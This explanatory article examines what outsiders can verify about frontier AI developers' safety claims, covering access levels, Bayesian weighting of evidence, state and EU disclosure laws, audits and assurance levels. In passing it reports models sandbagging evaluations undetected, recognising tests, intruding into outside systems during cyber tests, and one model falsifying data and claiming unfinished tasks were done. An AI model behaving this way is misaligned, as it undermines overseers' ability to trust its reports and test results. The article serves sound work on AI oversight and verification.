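# What outsiders can verify about frontier AI safety claims without seeing the evidence

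## What is a frontier safety claim, and what does it take to check one?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A few companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When one of these companies releases a model, it usually publishes a document, often called a system card, that describes what the model can do, what might go wrong and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The document contains conclusions and selected results, but much of the underlying evidence stays inside the company.

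A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, safeguard or practice keeps a stated risk below a stated level. In the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developer did not intend) as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had left the company less certain. Such levels are hard to check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verifying a claim as confirming whether a specific statement is true, and found that companies had mostly not yet made statements specific enough to verify.

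### Who does the checking, and what developers keep from them

The outsiders who might check a claim have different relationships with developers. Private evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deceptive behaviour, negotiate terms with each developer. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also test some models before release, with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Brundage and colleagues put the whole field at only a few hundred full-time staff in early 2026.

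Regulators have legal powers that evaluators lack, but the laws they work with mainly require documents. The code of practice for the European Union's AI Act requires its signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the code does not specify what this means in practice. California's SB 53 relies on disclosure and incident reports. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have required a third-party safety determination. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) criticises legislators for dropping that requirement while keeping the language about catastrophic risk. The public has the published account and, once the model is on sale, the product.

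Some of the secrecy is reasonable. Even limited access can expose trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who receives log-probabilities, which show how probable the model rated each possible next word, may be able to infer the model's size and parts of its design. Secrecy also helps security, because anyone who can probe the filters that block dangerous requests learns where they fail, and attackers could use that knowledge if it leaked. Developers also withhold details of how they think a model might help someone build a biological or chemical weapon, since a careful description of the threat would partly serve as instructions. Brundage and colleagues accept all of these reasons but think they explain only part of what companies leave out.

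*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, observes that the Biological Weapons Convention has no formal verification protocol partly because inspectors would have had to learn the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology firms. It argues that inspections harm the inspected party mostly by revealing information beyond whether it complied. A check that established compliance and revealed nothing else would involve no trade-off between verification and confidentiality. Sealed computing hardware and cryptographic proofs attract interest because they aim to provide such a check.

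### Five kinds of claim

Safety claims differ a good deal in what it would take to check them. Recent statements by OpenAI and Anthropic include an example of each main kind.

1. The developer took a particular step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the model GPT-6 Astra lists an alignment evaluation that a model must clear before the company's own staff may use it.
2. The model has an ability. Astra meets what OpenAI calls its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI sets two conditions, either of which is enough. A model may be able to find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it may be able to plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only the goal.
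3. The model lacks an ability. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes the claim that its models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", roughly the skills a model would need to do harm unnoticed.
4. A safeguard works. OpenAI states that Astra resists jailbreaks, the tricks users employ to get forbidden help out of a model, significantly better than its predecessor did.
5. The model has no hidden objective, meaning a goal that influences its behaviour and that it does not reveal. Anthropic comes close to this when it claims that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely in its models.

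A statement that a model has a dangerous ability counts as a safety claim because precautions depend on it, even though it is more an admission than a reassurance. For example, OpenAI tied stricter isolation and wider monitoring of Astra to the model's cyber skills. Real safety arguments also combine different kinds of claims. Anthropic's report argues that its models probably could not do serious harm covertly, that they probably have no severe hidden misalignment, and that safeguards would probably catch much of the harm if they did. Each of these claims needs different evidence, so an outsider who confirms one has not confirmed the others.

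### Why absence is the hard case

A developer can prove that a model has an ability by having it perform the task in front of a witness. Harack and colleagues compare this with nuclear weapons, where the established way for a state to prove that it has one is to detonate it. No similar demonstration can prove that a model lacks an ability. A model that fails a task may be unable to do it, or the tester may have phrased the request badly, allowed too little time or withheld a tool that a real attacker would have. Testers try to reduce this uncertainty through elicitation, which means using prompting, tools or further training to bring out the model's full ability. They can never be sure they have brought out all of it, so the worst behaviour a test finds is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

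A model that fails a task 100 times in a row may still be able to do it. If its true success rate were 3%, this would happen about one time in twenty, and an attacker who made a few hundred attempts could expect several successes. The calculation also covers only the prompts and tools that the tester used. Claims that a safeguard works have the same problem, because they amount to claiming that no practical way around it exists.

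These problems can arise without deception. Sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on a test, makes them worse, and the model itself may do it. When OpenAI's testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on evaluations without the monitors noticing. Because it was told to evade them, the result is evidence of what the model can do but provides little evidence of what it is inclined to do.

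A developer can also make a model underperform deliberately. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 described safeguards, invisible to the user, that would make the model less effective at AI development work. The methods included changing the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and applying a little extra training. Anthropic disclosed the practice, aimed it at users rather than evaluators, and withdrew it after researchers objected. A developer that wanted a low score on a test of dangerous abilities could use the same methods without disclosing them.

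Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. It differs from sandbagging, because a model may notice a test and still behave as it would have anyway. How often awareness matters in practice is hard to establish. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) examined Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic produced these figures using an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity and a judge that scores each transcript. In 43% of the audit transcripts, the judge's scores indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for the earlier Opus 5 was 32%. As cheema complains, Anthropic says little about how the choices changed, or by how much, so a reader cannot tell how far to discount the audit's reassuring results.

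Hidden objectives are the hardest to rule out, because there is no single task a model could fail that would count as evidence that it has none. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can show that an ability is present, or put bounds on bias, but cannot establish that a hidden objective is absent, since a model that conceals one can produce the same test results as a model without one. They also want evidence from inside the model, but concede that the methods for reading a model's internals are not mature enough to establish absence on their own.

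### What an outsider gets to see

Charnock and colleagues take their three levels of model access from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as log-probabilities or part of the model's internal activity. White-box access gives full use of the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and activations (the intermediate values it computes while running), so an evaluator can retrain the model or look inside it for signs of concealment.

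Documentary access, which is separate from access to the model, covers material such as training details, logs, internal test results and minutes of meetings. Brundage and colleagues call it "outside-the-box" access. Some evaluators have only this kind of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, is based solely on the company's internal version of that report. An evaluator with all of a model's weights would still need records or interviews to learn whether a required review took place before staff started using the model.

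Papers define these access labels differently. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, black-box access sometimes includes a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues classify custom retraining as white-box, but Brundage and colleagues classify it as outside-the-box. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which concerns investigations after an accident, applies "grey-box" to someone who has logs and prompts but cannot see the model's internals, and gives an external regulator as its typical black-box investigator. So when a company says an evaluator had grey-box access, it helps to ask for a list of what the evaluator could use. Brundage and colleagues also grade entire audits by how much the auditor has to take on trust, using a scale called AI Assurance Levels.

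### Authenticity and bearing

If an evaluator receives a file in which a model fails every question on a test of dangerous biology, two different things could be wrong with the file.

A file of test results is authentic if it comes from the right test on the right model and is unaltered and complete. A dishonest developer might test a weaker model, alter the scores or leave out the runs that went badly, but an honest developer can also lose track of evidence. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that this scan missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while assembling material to share with METR. The set contained a fourth incident, so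 the first disclosure was incomplete even though nobody had falsified anything. Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

The evidence might also be genuine but fail to support the conclusion. The test may have been too easy to pass, or the elicitation too weak to show what the model can do. The worrying case is a deceptive model that could have answered the questions but withheld the answers. The developer may then be as badly misled as everyone else, even if it reports the results honestly.

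Remedies for problems of authenticity do little for problems of bearing, and vice versa. Tamper-resistant hardware might prove that this exact model produced this exact score, but if the model was sandbagging, the authentic score means very little. A method for detecting concealment doesn't help if the developer has secretly substituted a different model for the test. The two problems are sometimes hard to separate. A dishonest developer can pick a weak test, which reduces the result's bearing on the safety claim, though an evaluator who sees the test has a chance of noticing. If the developer trains a special copy of the model to fail, the tested model is no longer the one it will release, so the problem is again one of authenticity.

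### How far evidence should move a belief

Bayes' rule gives a way to say how much a piece of evidence is worth. In its odds form it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds measure how confident someone was in the claim before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds measure how confident they should be afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

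Suppose a developer claims that its model lacks some dangerous ability, and an outsider is 80% confident that the claim is true, which is odds of 4 to 1. All the numbers in this example are invented. The developer then publishes a statement that it followed its safety process. If 95% of developers whose claim is true issue such a statement, and so do 80% of those whose claim is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. The odds rise to 4.75 to 1, which is a confidence of about 83%.

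| Evidence | Probability if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process statement | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | about 83% |
| Passed test | 95% | 30% | 3.17 | about 93% |
| Passed test, if a capable model would sandbag | 95% | 95% | 1 | 80% |

The test is much stronger evidence than the statement because models that have the ability usually fail it. It would lose its value if those models sandbagged and passed 95% of the time. If the outsider thinks that one in five of the capable models would sandbag, a pass brings confidence to about 90%, and if half of them would, to about 86%. A developer that can fake a pass whenever its claim is false also brings the likelihood ratio down to 1, so an outsider has to rule out both sandbagging and forgery before giving the test its full weight.

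A sceptic who began at 50% would reach only 54% after the process statement and 76% after the passed test. People can disagree about the starting point and still agree about the ratio, so the ratio is the better measure of a method. The ratio also explains why a demonstration settles the question when the claim is that a model *has* an ability. A model that cannot write a working exploit will almost never produce one, so the ratio for a working exploit is very large.

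Several modest pieces of evidence can make a strong case, because their likelihood ratios multiply, but only if each would mislead independently of the others. Anthropic's claim that unknown severe pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" rests on four sub-claims, each of which supports only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, the particular training these models received and a direct assessment of their alignment. Combining them to reach "very unlikely" is sound to the extent that they would go wrong for different reasons. If both these models and earlier ones were good at concealing misalignment, the track record and the direct assessment could both be misleading, and multiplying their ratios would count the same reassurance twice.

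## What does a company's account of its own process tell the public?

Most of what the public knows about a frontier model's safety comes from documents its developer wrote. A safety framework sets out in advance how the company will test for severe risks, which results it would treat as dangerous and what precautions would follow. OpenAI calls its version the Preparedness Framework. The system card for each model then describes how the testing went. Some companies also publish risk reports, which argue that the remaining risk from their models is acceptable.

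Much of what a company says about its own process is process-only disclosure. The company states which steps it took and who approved them, but leaves out the results or data that would let others check its conclusion. An invented but typical example is "We completed our biological risk evaluation before release, and our safety committee reviewed the findings." If the company is honest, the reader learns that an evaluation and a review took place, but not what the evaluation found or whether the committee had doubts.

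### What a reader can check from the page

A reader who has only the published documents can still check that they exist and compare their dates with the model's release date to see whether they appeared on time. The reader can also check the documents against each other. If a company promises four tests in its framework and reports three in its system card, at least one promised test is missing from the card. Old copies of a framework show whether the company has since raised a threshold or dropped a promise.

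Comparing a company's documents with each other is better for finding faults than for giving reassurance. An inconsistency is a sign of trouble, but the company writes all the documents and can easily make them agree. For example, OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation before internal use of a model. A reader can confirm that the overview for GPT-6 Astra lists this step and can look for a matching rule in the framework, but only someone with access to OpenAI's internal records can confirm that staff waited for the result.

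Readers also can't tell whether a summary is fair to the material it summarises. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for instance, has a public version and an internal one.

### What the law requires companies to publish

The large developers began publishing frameworks voluntarily, and several governments have since required it. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, takes effect the same day, but its most important duties start a year later. In the European Union, the duties come from the AI Act, and developers can show that they meet them by following the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*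 (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| Made public | Framework; a report with each model | Framework; a report with each model | Framework; a report with each model; redacted audit report | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce the risk |
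| Only to authorities | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 15 days | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Summaries of risk from internal use; incident reports within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

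The three state laws are very similar. They cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and place most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They address catastrophic risk, which they define as a material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

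A large developer must publish a framework and comply with it. With each new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators took part. It can include these summaries in a system card. The laws don't set a minimum length or level of detail for the summaries, so a few sentences might be enough. A frontier developer below the revenue threshold only has to publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

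The public learns much less about models that a company uses internally. Large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, and the state keeps it confidential. Incident reports are also exempt from public records laws. The public will instead get yearly overviews of anonymised, aggregated incident data, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's bill originally included the assessments of internal use in the public documents, but amendments removed them, according to an analysis prepared for the California Legislature.

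Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers therefore usually learn that something is missing, and an investigator can later compare the published version with the original.

The European arrangement gives the regulator more information than the state laws do, and the public less. Under the Code, a developer gives the EU's AI Office its unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include things the state laws do not require, such as criteria for when a risk is acceptable and an estimate of when one of the company's models will exceed the highest risk level any of them has reached. The public is entitled only to summarised versions, and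 only where publishing them is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

Following the Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show compliance with the AI Act by other means. The Act's duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later. Enforcement starts in 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

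### What could make a process statement worth more

In the earlier example with invented numbers, a process statement raised an outsider's confidence only from 80% to about 83%, because 80% of developers whose safety claim was false would have issued it too. The public can learn more from such a statement if something makes those developers less willing to issue it.

Legal liability is the most direct way to do this. All three states forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it. They also forbid large developers to mislead the public about whether they follow their own frameworks. Statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time are exempt. An honest oversight, such as the set of transcripts that Anthropic missed before its July 2026 disclosure, would probably be exempt. The exemption is sensible, but it means a prosecutor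 has to show more than that a statement was wrong.

The state penalties are small for companies of this size. A company with revenue of $500 million, the minimum to count as large, earns $1 million in about 18 hours. Both California and New York had considered higher penalties. California's amendments cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a tenfold cut in New York too, where the original maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Only the state attorney general can sue for these penalties. A lawsuit could also bring bad publicity and expose internal documents in court, so the deterrent is stronger than the fine alone.

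The European fines are much larger. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can fine a company with a turnover of €10 billion up to €300 million for intentional or negligent breaches (European Commission, *Article 101*). These include giving the Commission incorrect, incomplete or misleading information and refusing it access to a model that it wants to evaluate. But the rule on misleading information covers only what a company tells the Commission, so a misleading statement to the public would have to break another provision of the Act.

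A penalty only deters if someone is likely to discover the falsehood, and employees are best placed to do that. California bars developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar rules, but New York's new article has no whistleblower section.

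The chance that someone reports a false account could be large even if each employee is unlikely to speak up. Suppose ten people know that a company misreported a test, and each has an independent 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. In practice the chances aren't independent, because colleagues share the same loyalties and fears. California's whistleblower protection covers reports to the authorities and managers but not to journalists, and the amendments removed contractors from it. The public might hear of a report only if the attorney general acted on it.

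Later incidents can also expose a false statement. If a company claims its safeguards prevent a certain kind of harm and that harm then happens, everyone can see that something was wrong. But the legal definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. Most of its categories require death, injury or catastrophic damage. The remaining one covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic disclosed that its models had intruded into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, although those intrusions would probably not have met this definition.

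Liability, whistleblowers and investigations after an incident deter only developers who know that their claim is false. Suppose half of the developers with a false claim know it is false, and misleading tests have fooled the other half. Those who don't know will issue the process statement 95% of the time, as often as developers whose models are safe. If those who do know issue it 65% of the time, the average is 80%, as in the original example. A law that deterred every knowing falsehood would lower the average to 47.5%. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.95 / 0.475 = 2, and the outsider's confidence would rise from 80% to about 89%.

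More generally, if *u* is the share of false claims that developers sincerely believe, and sincere developers all issue the statement equally often, then

highest possible likelihood ratio = 1 / *u*

however heavy the penalty. If models became good at hiding dangerous abilities from the companies that test them, *u* would approach 1 and even a perfectly enforced ban on lying would add almost nothing.

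### A dispute about one sentence in a framework

An early dispute under SB 53 shows how much outsiders can check using public documents. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as having High capability in cybersecurity, a level in its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, the framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, and OpenAI had not put them in place.

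OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had meant to require these safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said it had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex, based on proxy tests and the judgement of its internal experts, and that it was confident it had complied with the law.

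If the Midas Project's reading of the framework is right, the model's autonomy doesn't matter, and the case for a breach rests on what OpenAI published. If OpenAI's reading is right, the question is whether the model lacked long-range autonomy, and outsiders have to rely on the company's tests and experts to answer it. Good faith may not settle the legal question, because SB 53 exempts sincere and reasonable statements from its ban on misleading the public but has no such exemption from the separate duty to comply with the framework. A finding for either side would not establish how dangerous the model was.

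The dispute also shows the benefits of process disclosure. It takes little extra work, since a company that has already done the safety work only has to write it up. Latham & Watkins, in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), expects that developers who already comply in California and New York will need only modest adjustments to meet the same duties in Illinois. The public gets a written commitment. Without a published framework, the Midas Project would have had no commitment to hold OpenAI to. Before SB 53, a breach would have been embarrassing but not in itself a violation of a state safety law.

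Disclosure also exposes omissions. A developer required to report how much outside evaluators were involved must either describe their work or admit that there was none. Readers can then compare companies and ask why one skipped a test that its competitors ran.

A binding framework gives the company writing it a reason to be vague, because a promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a promise of a specific safeguard at a specific threshold. New York may reduce this problem a little by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic, whereas California requires them only to describe how they approach it. Companies can also revise their frameworks, and all three state laws give them 30 days to publish a material change and the reason for it. Until they do, readers may be comparing a company's conduct with rules it has already replaced.

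### Do the laws ask for more than anyone can verify?

Seth and Sankarapu tried to measure the difference between what governance documents demand and what outsiders can check. They listed 21 instruments, including laws, voluntary standards and the companies' own frameworks. For each one, they estimated the access that its accepted evidence presumes and the access that evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute routinely had under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025. They rated both on a scale with five steps: using the model, reading documents, seeing some of the model's internals, full access, and inspection by state officials with legal powers. An "audit gap" exists where evaluators had less access than the instrument presumes.

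Green meant that an instrument had no gap, amber that better access arrangements could close the gap, and red that closing it would take access that verifiers don't have at scale. Sixteen of the 21 instruments were amber. SB 53, the vetoed SB 1047 and the EU AI Act's provisions on high-risk systems were red. A United Nations resolution was not coded. Only Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, was even partly green. It mostly covers claims that tests can settle, such as how a system performs on specified inputs or whether its measured bias stays within a documented limit.

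The paper's colour ratings depend heavily on how it interprets the texts, as SB 53 shows. Its table lists the same presumed access, use of the model plus documents, for SB 53 and for the EU's rules on the most capable general-purpose models, yet the paper rates the EU rules amber and SB 53 red. The red rating depends on reading SB 53 as requiring developers to know that their models have no hidden objectives, which nobody can verify from tests and documents. The statute doesn't mention hidden objectives. It requires developers to assess catastrophic risk, including the risk of a model evading control, and to summarise their findings. Someone who reads it as a disclosure law could reasonably choose a different colour.

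Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 rows against the primary texts and relied on secondary sources for the rest. SB 53 was one of the four, but they wrote that it has no civil penalties, when the law provides for penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

They tested how sensitive the result is to their choices. They took the five amber ratings they considered most open to dispute and recoded them green for claims that tests can settle. They report that 17 of the 21 instruments would still have a gap for at least one kind of claim. However, every version of this test assumes that the instruments call for proof that a dangerous property is absent, so it can't reassure a reader who rejects that assumption. They also acknowledge that the gap may be partly intentional, since regulators in other fields often require a sound process because they can't verify the outcome.

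The inventory is therefore better evidence that current rules leave the hardest claims unchecked than that they require the impossible. Seth and Sankarapu's most useful recommendation, which doesn't depend on the inventory's colours, is that laws should specify what tests and documents can establish, and should treat claims that a hidden property is absent differently from claims that a test can settle.

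### What a compliance review adds

Outsiders can get past some of the limits of published documents if an independent reviewer reads the internal ones. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) examines reviews in which an independent party assesses whether a company is following its own framework. Homewood and colleagues expect such reviews to improve compliance and to give assurance to people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks include expense, the security risk of letting outsiders see sensitive material, and possible damage to the company's reputation. The paper sets out minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of the review.

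An outside review makes a company's statement about its process more informative because the company no longer controls all the evidence for it. If the company writes that a committee reviewed the test results before release, the reviewer can read the minutes, compare their date with the release date and ask the members what they saw. A company willing to lie would then also need forged records or a careless or dishonest reviewer.

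An Illinois law requires each large developer to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins note that neither California nor New York has an equivalent. The law settles most of the design questions that Homewood and colleagues raise. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what it published, but it may insist that the auditor read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, describe any material deviations and assess its internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

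Even the state authorities receive the redacted copy, so they have to trust the auditor about the parts they cannot see. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of suitable auditors, since traditional audit firms may lack AI safety expertise and AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or the required independence.

The text that the Illinois General Assembly considered before final passage directs the auditor to check compliance with the whole section on frameworks and reports, including its ban on misleading statements. It seems the auditor could therefore also compare the public summary of a risk assessment with the unredacted original, which readers of the public documents cannot see, and report whether the summary gave a fair picture.

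A model can be unsafe even when its developer complies in full. The state laws list the topics that a framework must cover, but the company chooses the tests, thresholds and precautions. For example, a framework might require a 200-question biology test and block release if the model answers more than 60% correctly. An auditor could confirm that the company tested the right model, that the model scored 41% and that the committee approved the release beforehand. The model could still seriously help someone build a weapon if the questions missed the skills that matter, the threshold was too high or the model gave wrong answers on purpose.

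The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al.) requires signatories to assess, at least once a year, whether their framework is adequate for the risks their models pose and whether they have followed it. But the signatories carry out this assessment themselves, and the Code states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act.

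## What can an evaluator establish with structured access?

A reviewer can confirm from a company's internal records that it ran its biology test before release. To find out whether the test would have caught a dangerous model, someone usually has to work with the tested model. Structured access means access to a model or confidential material beyond what the public gets, within limits set by contracts, premises or technical controls. Each degree of access makes some new check possible. Companies don't always grant these degrees in the same order, so an evaluator may see training records without ever having the model's weights.

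### From the public product to the weights

Anyone with an account can send prompts to a released model and show from its answers that it has an ability or that a safeguard fails. An evaluator who signs up as an ordinary customer also has some protection against the company substituting a different model, since the company doesn't know which customer is the evaluator. But testing can only begin after release, and when the model refuses a request, the evaluator often can't tell whether it could have complied.

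Pre-release access lets an evaluator find a problem while the company can still delay the launch, but the time is usually short. According to miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the UK AI Security Institute received an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch, tested Claude Opus 4.5 for eight days and had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes testers who now sometimes get days where they used to get weeks. They often share one interface with other testers and reach its usage cap before they can finish a large test. That leaves little time for good elicitation.

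With early access, the company chooses which version to supply, so the snapshot an evaluator tests may differ from the model customers get.

Evaluators still reach conclusions this way. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max sometimes falsified data, pretended to have finished tasks or denied its own earlier actions. Apollo also judged that the model was likely not capable of causing catastrophic harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend. This second finding is that a capability is absent, so it is only as strong as Apollo's attempts to elicit that capability.

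Developers can also give evaluators a version of the model without safeguards, though they have not always done so. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a review of what companies had published about early outside testing, found that Google DeepMind gave outsiders Gemini 1.0 Ultra only with its safety training and filters. Testing that version measures what an ordinary user can get from the model. Someone who defeats the safeguards, or steals the weights and runs the model without them, may get much more. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to test "helpful-only" models, which developers train to follow instructions without refusing harmful ones. Comparing the two versions also shows how much protection the safeguards provide.

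A model's written reasoning can help explain a result, but only to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. A model that fails a chemistry question on purpose may write that the question looks like a test and that it should hold back. An evaluator who sees only the answer would miss this. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants in a simulated AI company. They had the full reasoning for the three Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5, so they had less evidence for interpreting GPT-5's behaviour.

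Fine-tuning, or further training, elicits a model's abilities more forcefully than prompting does. An evaluator can train the model on worked examples of a task, which may stop it from refusing and may also bring out an ability it was withholding. If the model still fails, that is better evidence of inability than a failure after prompting alone.

With access to a model's weights and activations, an evaluator can look for internal signals that the model recognises a test, interfere with them and see whether its behaviour changes. Apollo Research considers this kind of access necessary because of this "evaluation awareness", but the methods are still too immature to prove that nothing is hidden.

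Structured access mostly makes the evidence bear more strongly on the safety claim. In the earlier example with invented numbers, 95% of models without a dangerous ability passed a test, and so did 30% of those with it, for a likelihood ratio of 3.17. Suppose that removing safeguards and fine-tuning the model cut the pass rate for models with the ability to 10%. The ratio would rise to 9.5, and a pass would take an outsider from 80% confidence that the model lacks the ability to about 97%.

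Now suppose that one in ten developers with a false claim secretly supplies a weaker model, which passes 95% of the time. The share of false claims that survive the test becomes

0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 18.5%

and the ratio falls to about 5.1. Even if elicitation were perfect, the substituted models would still pass, and the ratio could not exceed 10. In general, if a share *s* of developers with false claims substitute a harmless model, no amount of work on the model they supply can raise the ratio above 1/*s*.

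Evaluators have some ways to detect a substitution. They can build a statistical signature from the tested model's answers and compare it with the released product's. They can also interview the people who ran the tests and ask for testing logs and records of computing use, which may show whether the company left out bad runs. But the company wrote those records and employs those people, as in a compliance review.

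### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues apply their AI Assurance Levels to audits of whole companies, because an auditor can assess a model correctly but misjudge the company's risk. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways to make one.

- The auditor examines the company's best-known model and misses a riskier one that staff use internally.
- The company changes a filter, a tool or an instruction after the audit, so the findings no longer describe the system in use.
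- Each component is safe when tested alone, but the components are dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but the computers that store the weights are not.

An auditor at a higher level rules out more of these errors and relies less on the company's statements. Each level in the table includes the access granted at the levels below it, and the costs are rough estimates by Brundage and colleagues.

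| Level | Access | Duration and cost | What the auditor takes on trust | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Interface to several versions, with written reasoning and output probabilities; filters can be switched off; a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Most company statements | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; gaps between documents and practice; any intentional concealment |
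| 2, moderate | Grey-box access with all safeguards removable; samples of logs and training data; computing records; staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems outside the samples; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; authority to examine any system or decision | Several years; several million dollars a year | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Collusion; compromised monitoring or hardware |
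| 4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Well-studied cryptography | Entirely new ways of cheating |

The levels support different conclusions. After a level 1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of testing turned up no evidence that a system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At level 2, the auditor could add that they had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release rule. A level 3 auditor could state that the company had conducted no hidden training run above an agreed size. Level 4 uses a standard from arms control and is meant to convince a party who assumes that the company, or a rival country, will exploit any chance to cheat.

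In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described level 1 as the peak of current practice. In the best outside assessments at the time, an evaluator had a few weeks with an interface and relied on the company for most other information. They thought level 2 would be feasible by mid-2026 if companies and auditors invested in ways to protect trade secrets and agreed on standard methods. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

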